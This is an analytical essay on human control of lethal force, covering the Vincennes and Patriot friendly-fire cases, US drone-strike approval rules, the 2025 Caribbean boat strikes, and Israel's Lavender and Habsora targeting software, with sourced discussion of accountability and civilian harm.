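The crew's first error came when the ship's identification supervisor announced that the airliner was an F-14. Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio queries, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner answered only in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use, and Aegis recorded this correctly. But the supervisor was also using a separate device that listened for replies from a chosen area. He pointed it at the airliner over Bandar Abbas. The listening area had to be moved by hand, and he left it there for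 almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew on. Fogarty thought the device had picked up a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's weather.

The second error was about altitude. The sailor coordinating information about aircraft began to call out that the target was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused range, which was falling, with altitude. Two Navy medical officers proposed "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone under stress bends new information to fit what he already believes. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner did not descend to that height until 33 seconds after the missile struck.

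Captain Will Rogers might have caught the mistake, but the ship's large screens could not display altitude, and he was using his screen to follow the gunboats. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books fell off the desks. Rogers relied on his air-warfare adviser. The adviser, who said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them," passed on the report of a descent without checking the console in front of him.

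Officers' estimates of how long Rogers had after first hearing of a possible threat range from three and a half to five minutes. His real choice took less than one minute of that time. He wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, because an Iranian fighter might carry missiles with a range of about 13 miles. Firing took several people, but no step required anyone to check the altitude again. An officer ordered the target taken, the missile supervisor asked him to confirm the order and pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and Rogers turned a key.

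People made and carried out the decision after they had misread information from an automated system. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another.

Rogers's superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, approved the shot by radio from a ship in Bahrain and told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable data link to the Vincennes, so he relied on the same mistaken report as Rogers. Like the circular check of the embassy's coordinates in 1999, his approval added no new information.

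The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty believed that Rogers might have held his fire had he relied on the ship's data alone. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed anything. He argued that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crist's argument about altitude is stronger. Rogers had already held off at 20 miles because the aircraft was emitting no military radar signals, so he was still weighing evidence, and a report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him wait again.

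Crowe's defence also shows how much depended on the default label. He discounted the airliner's transponder code, its place in the air corridor and its altitude, because an attacker could imitate all three. The pilot then had few ways to show he was harmless except to answer the warnings or turn away. He was busy with take-off and two control centres, and Fogarty concluded that he probably was not listening to the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

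Past experience misled the crews too. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. Yet more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the region.

On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, the captain judged the same aircraft to be no threat. Two of his crew recalled recognising it as a regular passenger flight and telling an officer, who didn't remember hearing this. The Sides had less advanced equipment than the Vincennes, but its captain had an easier decision because the airliner was not heading for his ship.

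Fogarty's team had no flight recorder or wreckage from Iran, and the Navy was investigating its own men. The team's finding on altitude is still hard to doubt, because it contradicts the Navy's first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe, the country's most senior officer, initially said the airliner was diving, too fast and outside its corridor. The crew's mistake had reached him through the chain of command. No one was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays.

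### A Tornado and an F/A-18

Fifteen years later, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews erred by believing what their screens showed. Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. The battery fired and killed both airmen.

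The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describes the battery's operation as "autonomous", meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves after the computer had classified the target and their IFF query had gone unanswered. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement.

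Most of the errors behind that minute dated from before it began.

| What went wrong | What people could have done beforehand |
|---|---|
| The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending aircraft could match them | Limit the criteria to missiles that Iraq was known to have |
| The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power, without warning the airmen | Test IFF by radio after take-off and fit a reliable cockpit warning |
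| The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used | Deliver and load the codes before the battery went into action |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw only part of the air picture | Wait for the equipment, or restrict the battery's authority to fire |
| The published route home took no account of where the batteries were | Plan routes and battery positions together |
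| The Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Train them on friendly aircraft as well as missiles |

The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting would have been hard for soldiers who believed a missile was coming at them. According to a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal, the crew were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Army admitted in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that it had trained Patriot officers mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skill in following the wider air picture had "atrophied".

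After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

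An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the director had done what the Army trained him to do. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has a reason to see both accidents as proof that he was right. Still, by his account, the director gave an order without knowing what it would do, which is a failure of control.

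The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reached similar conclusions about both shootings. It found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot batteries had too little information about the airspace around them. It called the operating procedure "largely automatic" and said operators had learned to trust the software. The board's full report is classified and its public summary is only a few pages long, so less evidence is available on the F/A-18 than on the Tornado.

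The board counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, the system's main task, of which eight succeeded and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot's two mistaken shootings amount to an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 sorties. But they also made up 18% of its 11 engagements, the figure that led an Army general to ask the U.S. Army Research Laboratory to study how Patriot operators performed. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a worrying share of the few targets that even very accurate software picks out will be false.

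General Michael Vane described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator who sees almost no false alarms in training has no reason to expect one during that minute. This is automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in experiments. The Army had made it worse by training operators to trust the system.

### Whether a setting counts as a decision

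Leaders and senior commanders influenced the shots at Flight 655, the Tornado and the F/A-18 in advance, through rules of engagement, default labels, training and the decision to use the automatic mode, but no politician chose to fire. Such engagements happen too fast for leaders to do much more. In 1962, Robert McNamara had time to forbid anyone to fire on a tanker because it was still a day away from the quarantine line.

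There is a good case that choosing settings in advance is real control. The people who choose them have days or months, and they can consult lawyers, engineers and intelligence officers. A setting still applies when a battery has lost contact with headquarters. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) notes that automated air defences fire without human intervention only within narrow bounds that people set beforehand. Settings also change in response to events. Captains became readier to fire after the attack on the Stark, and commanders put Patriot launchers on standby within days of the Tornado's loss. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a decision made in seconds can be meaningful control, but they set conditions on training and information that the Patriot batteries of 2003 would have had trouble meeting.

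The opposing argument is that settings are too coarse. The category "anti-radiation missile", though it sounds precise, in practice included a Tornado on its way to land. People in different places also control different settings, and no one may understand how they combine. In the F/A-18 case, standby was a sensible precaution and automatic mode was familiar, but the combination meant that an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. A defence minister who approves the rules of engagement may also never see the software's criteria, which determine which aircraft can be attacked under those rules.

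Some of the coarseness comes from applying one habit to very different risks. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a Patriot crew that misses a ballistic missile might allow thousands of deaths, while one that mistakenly shoots down a military aircraft might kill fewer than ten people. If lives were all that mattered and every weapon hit, a crew should fire when the probability of a real attack exceeds the deaths from a mistaken shot divided by the combined deaths from both errors. The first two rows below use invented figures, and the third uses the death tolls from the Stark and Flight 655.

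| What the track might be | Deaths if it is an attack and the crew holds fire | Deaths if it is harmless and the crew fires | Chance of attack needed to justify firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ballistic missile aimed at a town, or a friendly jet | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| A missile aimed at a battery's ten soldiers, or a friendly jet | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| A fighter attacking a warship, or a full airliner | 37 | 290 | 89% |

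This calculation shows why training crews to fire early makes sense against a ballistic missile but much less sense in the other two cases. It is not a legal test, and it leaves out the loss of the ship or radar and any later attack that a lost radar would have stopped. No crew can do such calculations in a minute, but commanders can do them in advance and set the criteria and the mode separately for each kind of threat. That would give commanders finer control without slowing anyone down.

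The two inquiries seem to recommend opposite remedies. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data, whereas the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over the machine. But neither crew could easily check what it had been told. Crowe wanted the large screens on Aegis ships to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The board wanted better links between Patriot and other air defences, and suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. The U.S. Army later said it had changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics.

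Even with good settings, engineers cannot decide how much risk a ship should accept. Fogarty proposed telling Iran that American ships would treat aircraft over the Gulf as harmless only above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected the proposal because the United States was already dealing with the matter through the international civil aviation body. The rule would have been clear and easy to program, but Flight 655 was climbing to an assigned height of 14,000 feet, so it would still have been treated as a possible threat. To protect such flights, a government would have to tell its captains to wait longer before firing and accept the risk that a captain might wait too long.

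## White House approval of drone strikes and the 2025 boat strikes

The captain of the Vincennes had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire on Flight 655. A drone can circle above a house for hours, so senior officials have time to debate the strike before it fires. Since 2001 the United States has used drones against suspected terrorists in Yemen, Somalia, Pakistan and other countries on which it had not declared war. The White House has written rules on who must approve those strikes. Barack Obama issued one set in 2013, Donald Trump replaced it in 2017, Joe Biden replaced Trump's in 2022, and Trump loosened the rules again in 2025.

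### From a name to a strike

According to a leaked study cited in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 already required the consent of seven decision-makers, including the president, and a single objection stopped a strike. Commanders also needed two independent kinds of intelligence that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group.

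Such a rule prevents bad strikes but also blocks good ones. Suppose each of the seven independently objects to 30% of bad strikes and 5% of good ones (these numbers are invented). Together they would stop 92% of the bad strikes, but also 30% of the good ones. They would stop fewer of both if they all relied on the same file.

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) turned approval into a formal sequence. It applied outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities", the government's term for places it treated as battlefields, such as Afghanistan. For a named person, the steps were as follows:

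1. An agency that carries out strikes, such as the Pentagon, drew up a plan stating its aims, its legal basis, the aircraft it might use and how long its authority would last. Lawyers and senior officials reviewed the plan, and the president approved or rejected it.
2. The agency nominated a person to kill under the plan, once its own chief lawyer had confirmed that he was a lawful target. Its profile of him had to mention gaps and contradictions in the intelligence.
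3. The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence from several agencies, wrote its own assessment. Lawyers at the White House consulted the Justice Department.
4. The deputy heads of eight government bodies discussed the case. They considered whether the person posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons", whether anything short of killing him would reduce the threat, and how a strike would affect politics in the region.
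5. The heads of those bodies, known as the Principals, gave their final positions. If they all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing after informing the president. The president decided if they disagreed and the agency still wanted to proceed, or if the target was American.
6. Before firing, the agency needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. It also had to conclude that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable option existed.

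The president also decided whether an agency could depart from its plan to act against a fleeting target. He approved the framework and settled the hard cases, but the guidance did not require him to choose every person targeted. For targets such as a car bomb or an explosives store, the agency could use its own approval process within the plan.

Requiring "near certainty" that a strike would harm no civilians is much stricter than the law of war, which permits some expected civilian deaths if they are not excessive. But the standard set no numerical threshold, and the guidance did not count people as non-combatants if they were taking part in hostilities or belonged to an enemy force. A strike that killed a farmer whom analysts had mistaken for a fighter could therefore look like a success. The Intercept (2016) complained that the released text did not reveal what kind of intelligence was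 required before officials could kill someone.

In January 2015 an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama took responsibility and said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of them. His officials had been confident that the compound held no civilians. They had time and authority, but they did not know the hostages were there.

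### The rules of 2017, 2022 and 2025

| Rules | What the president decided | Who else could approve | Main standards | Commanders' freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Plans, disputed names, American targets | The agency head, if the Principals agreed | The person poses an imminent threat; near certainty about the target's presence and civilian safety | To act within an approved plan |
| 2017 | Action against a new terrorist group, and some other cases | Officials at a level set in advance | The group is fighting or threatening the United States; near certainty about civilian safety | To run a continuing campaign once officials had approved it |
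| 2022 | Country plans and every named target | Nobody, unless the president had approved an exception | The person poses an imminent threat; near certainty about identity and civilian safety | To defend American and partner forces |
| 2025 | The decision to relax the rules | Commanders | A lower threshold, according to officials | To choose from a wider range of targets |

The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) moved the main test from the person to the group. Obama's guidance had required officials considering an attack on a terrorist group's driver to decide whether he himself threatened Americans, while Trump's rules let them approve it if he was a lawful target and his removal was "reasonably necessary" to efforts against the group. Agencies proposed "operating principles" that could cover a whole campaign and specify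 who would approve each type of operation. They had to report to White House staff within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign, whereas Obama's guidance had required a first report within 48 hours of each strike.

Biden restored the 48-hour deadline and the test of individual threat. His *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* also required the president to approve every named target. This was stricter than Obama's guidance, which let an agency head approve a named target when the Principals agreed, although a senior defence official told CBS News that Biden's policies were carbon copies of Obama's.

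In February 2025 the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met the leaders of U.S. Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive that gave commanders more latitude over whom to strike. He had Trump's approval, according to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*. Biden's strikes had usually targeted senior leaders, and the directive let commanders target lower-ranking members too. A defence official thought the change would weaken terrorist groups faster but raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. CBS News could not establish how many older safeguards survived.

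A president who delegates in this way keeps civilian control but gives up a chance to make a political judgement about each strike, such as whether it will lead an ally to stop cooperating with the United States.

### What the death counts can show

No single count covers all four sets of rules on the same basis. The Director of National Intelligence reported in 2016 that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants from January 2009 to December 2015. Independent groups' estimates for those years ranged from about 200 to 900. More than half of that period came before the 2013 guidance. For 2016, a full year under that guidance, the government reported 53 strikes and one non-combatant death. In 2019, Trump dropped the requirement to report these figures each year.

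The number of U.S. strikes in Somalia reveals very little about presidential review. U.S. Africa Command reported 47 strikes there in 2018 and 63 in 2019, after Trump had declared part of the country an area of active hostilities in March 2017. That declaration freed commanders there from Obama's approval process months before Trump replaced it. Under Biden, the command described most of its strikes in Somalia as defence of partner forces, which the 2022 memorandum let agencies carry out without the White House's approval.

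Anonymous officials quoted in The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) said the Pentagon had told Congress that its air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians and wounded almost 250. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238 dead and 467 injured. One attack on a migrant detention centre killed 68 people. The Pentagon was still reviewing 15 other attacks, so its total may rise.

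The disagreement over the strikes on alleged drug boats, which began in September 2025, is about whether the dead were civilians. The Pentagon reportedly counted no civilian deaths from the strikes in 2025, while The Intercept counted more than 120. Both accept that American forces killed the people on board. The Pentagon classifies them as "narcoterrorists", and The Intercept, which is openly hostile to the administration, classifies them all as civilians. By September 2026, 69 strikes had killed at least 231 people, according to CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean*. The running list in Turse (2025), *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People*, covers only strikes that the government has declared, and there may be others. Ecuadorian fishermen are suing the United States over a drone attack that sank their boat in March 2026, and the Pentagon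 denies involvement.

Even perfect casualty counts would not isolate the effect of who approves a strike. Presidents tend to loosen the rules when they want more strikes against more kinds of target, and both changes can raise the death toll. Suppose that, whoever approves them, every 100 strikes kill 5 civilians in open desert and 50 in towns. If one president authorises 80 desert strikes and 20 town strikes, and the next authorises 20 desert strikes and 80 town strikes, expected civilian deaths rise from 14 to 41 solely because more of the strikes are in towns.

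The Intercept reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and that U.S. Central Command cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. With fewer people counting civilian deaths, the military will probably confirm fewer of them, so the official toll could fall without the strikes becoming any safer.

### Leaders at the screen

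A drone sends video by satellite to its crew, and the same video can go to the Pentagon, the White House and a headquarters in North Carolina. Anyone who can see the video and reach the commander can tell him to wait, look again or stop. In 1962 Robert McNamara had to visit the Navy's operations room and question an admiral about ships that neither of them could see. In 2011 Obama followed the raid that killed Osama bin Laden from the White House while Admiral William McRaven commanded it from Afghanistan.

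Live video reduces one problem in Feaver's model of monitoring, because the leader no longer depends on the officer's report. A president who sees a bus approach a target can stop a strike that would damage an alliance. He will also find it harder to claim later that nobody told him. Friend notes in her CSIS analysis that footage of small events can spread around the world quickly, which gives the White House a reason to care about tactics.

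But officials who can watch may also want to be consulted, which causes delay, and they bring their own priorities. Chávez and Gannon quote a political appointee who said that officers take political risks to avoid operational ones, while civilians do the reverse. An official might cancel a sound strike out of nervousness, or insist on an unsound one because the target is famous.

Drone video also shows less than it seems to. A camera can show a man loading containers into a car but not what is in them. On 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours, concluded that it carried explosives and destroyed it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid group and had been carrying water. An official who starts watching near the end of such an operation sees less than the crew does and may not know which of the crew's beliefs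 are guesses.

Shared video can also make it unclear who is responsible. A commander whose superiors are watching may take their silence for consent, while they assume he would speak up if he had doubts. For these reasons, live video is a better basis for vetoing a strike than for ordering one. A leader can stop a strike because of one visible fact, such as a child in the yard, but to order one he needs to know who the people are and what is outside the frame.

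### The boat on 2 September 2025

In January 2025 Trump ordered the designation of drug cartels as foreign terrorist organisations. Air Force Times (2025) reported that a defence official linked this to the looser strike rules. On 2 September, in the first of the boat strikes, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean with 11 people aboard. Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, directed the attack from Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Hegseth watched part of it live.

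Lawmakers later saw a classified video, which two people described to Reuters. By their account, relayed in TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed*, a munition exploded above the crew and broke the boat apart. Two shirtless men, with no weapons or communications equipment, clung to the severed bow and tried to turn it over. Three more munitions then hit the wreckage and killed them. The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025) puts the time between the first strike and the later ones at about 45 minutes, and one of Reuters' sources said the video followed the men for about an hour.

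Bradley reasoned that cocaine was keeping the wreck afloat and that someone might recover it. He consulted the command's senior lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi. NextShark's *Military lawyer's role in Caribbean strike comes under scrutiny*, which summarises reporting by The Intercept, says Bradley told lawmakers she had judged another strike lawful and that nobody in the room had objected. The only public source for this is an anonymous lawmaker's account of what Bradley said, and Hamaguchi may remember her advice differently.

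People who saw the footage or heard briefings on it disagree about what the two men were doing. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said he saw them trying to right a boat loaded with drugs "so they could stay in the fight". Five people briefed on the operation thought the men's arm movements towards the aircraft looked like signals for help, rescue or surrender. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described "two individuals in clear distress", according to Castanet's *Lawmakers hear from Navy admiral who ordered attack*.

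### What Hegseth ordered

The Washington Post reported that before the attack Hegseth gave a spoken order to kill everyone on the boat, and that Bradley struck the survivors to comply with it. The White House denied that Hegseth gave such an order and said that the second strike was Bradley's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike* (2025). According to a New York Times account summarised by Air Force Times, Hegseth ordered a strike but not the killing of survivors. Lubin and Baio (2025) reported that Bradley told lawmakers in a closed session that Hegseth had not ordered the second missile. Members of both parties confirmed that Bradley had denied receiving an order to "kill them all".

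A fourth version may explain why the others conflict. The Independent's *Inside the tense moment an admiral decided to attack two shipwrecked passengers* (2025) reports that Hegseth's order was "to kill the passengers, sink the boat and destroy the drugs". If that is right, Hegseth may have said nothing about survivors, as Bradley's testimony implies, but an admiral who took the order literally could have considered it unfinished while two passengers were alive and part of the boat was afloat. Democrats have asked for the written orders, which would help to settle what Hegseth ordered.

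Hegseth says he watched the first strike, "didn't stick around" and went to his next meeting. In a transcript published by PBS, he says he saw no survivors because of the fire and smoke, and calls this "the fog of war". He says he learned of the second strike a couple of hours later, and has defended it as the correct decision by a commander with "complete authority".

Smoke may explain what Hegseth missed, but not Bradley's decision. Officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, that the Pentagon knew before the second strike that there were survivors. Bradley had a clear enough picture to reason about why the wreck was floating, some 45 minutes to think and a lawyer to consult. These were far better conditions than the captain of the Vincennes had. The second strike met most definitions of meaningful human control, but it may still have been a crime.

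The decision to attack the boat at all raises a different concern, about the information behind it. According to The Intercept, a senior Joint Staff officer said in a classified briefing that some of the 11 dead might have been victims of human trafficking. If so, the people who ordered and watched the first strike did not know whom they were killing. Like the officials who approved the 2015 strike on the al-Qaeda compound, they were senior, and no machine had rushed them.

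Hegseth's departure from the feed also shows that an official with access to live video of a strike may still not know about decisions made under his authority. He gave the original order, watched it being carried out, and left before the hardest decision. He then praised Bradley but repeatedly stressed that the decision had been Bradley's. For later strikes, U.S. Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America, announced that its forces had acted at Hegseth's direction. A defence secretary who takes public credit for directing a campaign also bears some responsibility for how commanders understand his orders.

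### When a soldier must refuse

American service members must obey lawful orders and may generally presume that an order is lawful. The presumption does not cover an order that any person of ordinary sense would recognise as criminal, and a service member who carries out such an order cannot use a superior's command as an excuse. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who are no longer fighting, and gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a "clearly illegal" order.

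A German court applied this principle at sea in 1921, when it convicted two submarine officers who had helped to fire on the lifeboats of the hospital ship Llandovery Castle. It rejected their defence that the captain had ordered the attack, because they must have known that killing defenceless people in lifeboats was unlawful.

Trump says the United States is in an "armed conflict" with the cartels. Many lawyers reject this, but the second strike is hard to justify either way. In an armed conflict, the two men were protected unless they resumed fighting. If there is no armed conflict, the rules resemble those for police, who may kill only to stop an immediate threat to life, and the first strike was probably unlawful too. Cotton's claim that the men wanted to "stay in the fight" is crucial to the defence. It is weak if they had no weapons, because people in the sea will try to right a boat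 whatever it carries. The government could argue that Bradley aimed at the cargo, but he would still have had to consider the men lying on top of it, and the Navy or Coast Guard might have been able to rescue them.

Who had a duty to refuse depends on what Hegseth said. If he ordered Bradley to leave no survivors, the order was unlawful and Bradley should have rejected it. If Bradley decided alone, the duty fell on the people who relayed his order and released the munitions. Bradley reportedly said that a military lawyer had approved the strike and no one in the room had objected. To refuse, a junior operator would have had to conclude from a video image that an admiral and a colonel were both plainly wrong. A lawyer's approval makes a criminal order much harder for the person carrying it out to recognize as criminal, though the order remains unlawful.

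Independent lawyers therefore matter more than the refusal rule alone suggests. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief", according to CBS News. No evidence shows that the dismissals influenced Hamaguchi, but a lawyer whose superiors have been dismissed has a reason to hesitate before saying no.

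An officer who doubts that an order is legal can also resign. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who commanded American forces in Latin America, reportedly resigned in December 2025 amid growing doubts about the legality of the strikes, according to House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on One Year of SOUTHCOM Boat Strikes* (2026). The strikes continued under his successor. Resigning may keep an officer from taking part in an attack he thinks is criminal, but it protects the people on the boat only if it changes someone else's mind.

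### What the inquiries examined

Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, promised in December 2025 to find "the ground truth". Six months later, his committee was still trying to obtain unedited video of the strikes. It proposed withholding 75% of Hegseth's travel budget until he supplied the footage and other overdue material, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026).

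In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether commanders followed the established targeting process. The review will not consider whether the strikes were legal, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*. A strike that followed every phase of the targeting cycle could pass the review and still be unlawful if it targeted people whom the law protects.

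Southern Command also paused the strikes in late June 2026, partly to help Venezuela after an earthquake and partly to examine its procedures. It resumed them in August with new guidance meant to improve how it identifies boats, according to an inspector general's report described in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. The command would not say what it had changed or whether it had been hitting the wrong boats. Its forces had killed about 190 people under the old guidance.

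Ben Saul, a United Nations special rapporteur, concluded in September 2026 that the campaign amounted to "serial extrajudicial killings", but his finding is not legally binding. In November, House Republicans blocked impeachment articles against Hegseth by 211 votes to 204. No official inquiry appears to have published a finding on whether the second strike of 2 September 2025 was lawful. On 30 November 2026, American forces attacked another boat and killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

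## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza and how people review them

Under Barack Obama's 2013 rules, the deputy heads of eight US government bodies discussed each named person an agency proposed to kill. Israeli officers had tens of thousands of names to consider after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and seizing roughly 250 hostages. Software found or sorted many of those names, but a person still had to approve each strike, so by the usual definitions the programs were decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. The Israeli army and some of its officers disagree about how meaningful that approval was.

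### From a score to a strike

The program for buildings and other objects is Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel". The army first used it in an operation in 2021, according to the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), which updated its description of the software in October 2026. Habsora combines intelligence from many sources and suggests objects that an armed group may be using. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation (Kingsley, 2024), describes a common use of such programs, in which software compared the location of a phone with its owner's home address. If the two roughly matched, the software recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to work out whether he was a wanted militant.

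Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said that the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day in May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates an increase of 72,900% if every day of the year matched that one. The comparison favors the machine because it sets a day of fighting against an ordinary year. It also counts suggested targets rather than strikes.

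Lavender deals with people. The most detailed account of it is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call that relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. By their account, a junior militant passed through these steps in the early weeks:

1. The army collected data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents through mass surveillance.
2. Data scientists trained Lavender on people whom the army already regarded as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned what these people had in common and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant.
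3. Officers chose a threshold score. Everyone above it became a potential target.
4. An officer checked that the person was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks.
5. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when the man entered his family's home.
6. Officers compared the expected number of civilian deaths with the number their orders allowed, and usually chose an unguided bomb to save the expensive ones.
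7. The air force bombed the house.

The threshold in the third step was not fixed. One of the six, a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lavender then also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

Some of the features used to score people are also ambiguous. The commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, wrote a book on such systems under a pen name. His examples of features that might raise a person's score include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. But people in a war zone lose phones, lend them to relatives and flee from one address to another.

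Training examples can cause further errors. A man who worked with Lavender's data scientists said they had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on such people will look for others who communicate as they do. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss the program in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026). Rehak describes its method as "positive-unlabeled learning", in which programmers supply examples of known members and many people of unknown status, but no list of confirmed civilians. If the program gives an unlabelled man a high score, nobody can tell from the data alone whether he is a militant or a civilian with a militant's old phone.

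### What the army denies

In April 2024 the IDF told The Guardian, in a reply it published, that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the IDF as calling Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

The army later described a much longer review than the one B. remembers. A trained analyst must examine the evidence independently and may not rely on Gospel or Lavender alone. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the military advantage against the expected civilian harm in that case. The IDF also says its procedures do not allow strikes on a whole category of people.

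These are rules, and the six officers described practice, so both accounts could be partly true. The denial that the army used prediction is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who ran Unit 8200's centre for data science and AI. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also insisted that people made the final decisions. Unlike the six officers, he was speaking in his official role and had no apparent reason to embarrass the army.

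Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, so their account is a partly independent check. Their sources described Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the army's version. But at least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some units would confirm a man as a militant only if they heard him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who worked that way. Most likely, +972 Magazine described some units accurately and others were more careful.

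The magazine's sources disagree on dates. Several said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without further checks. Another, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If both accounts are right, the permission came just as that bombing was ending. The sources may have served in different units or misremembered, but the discrepancy makes it hard to say how many deaths followed from unchecked use of Lavender.

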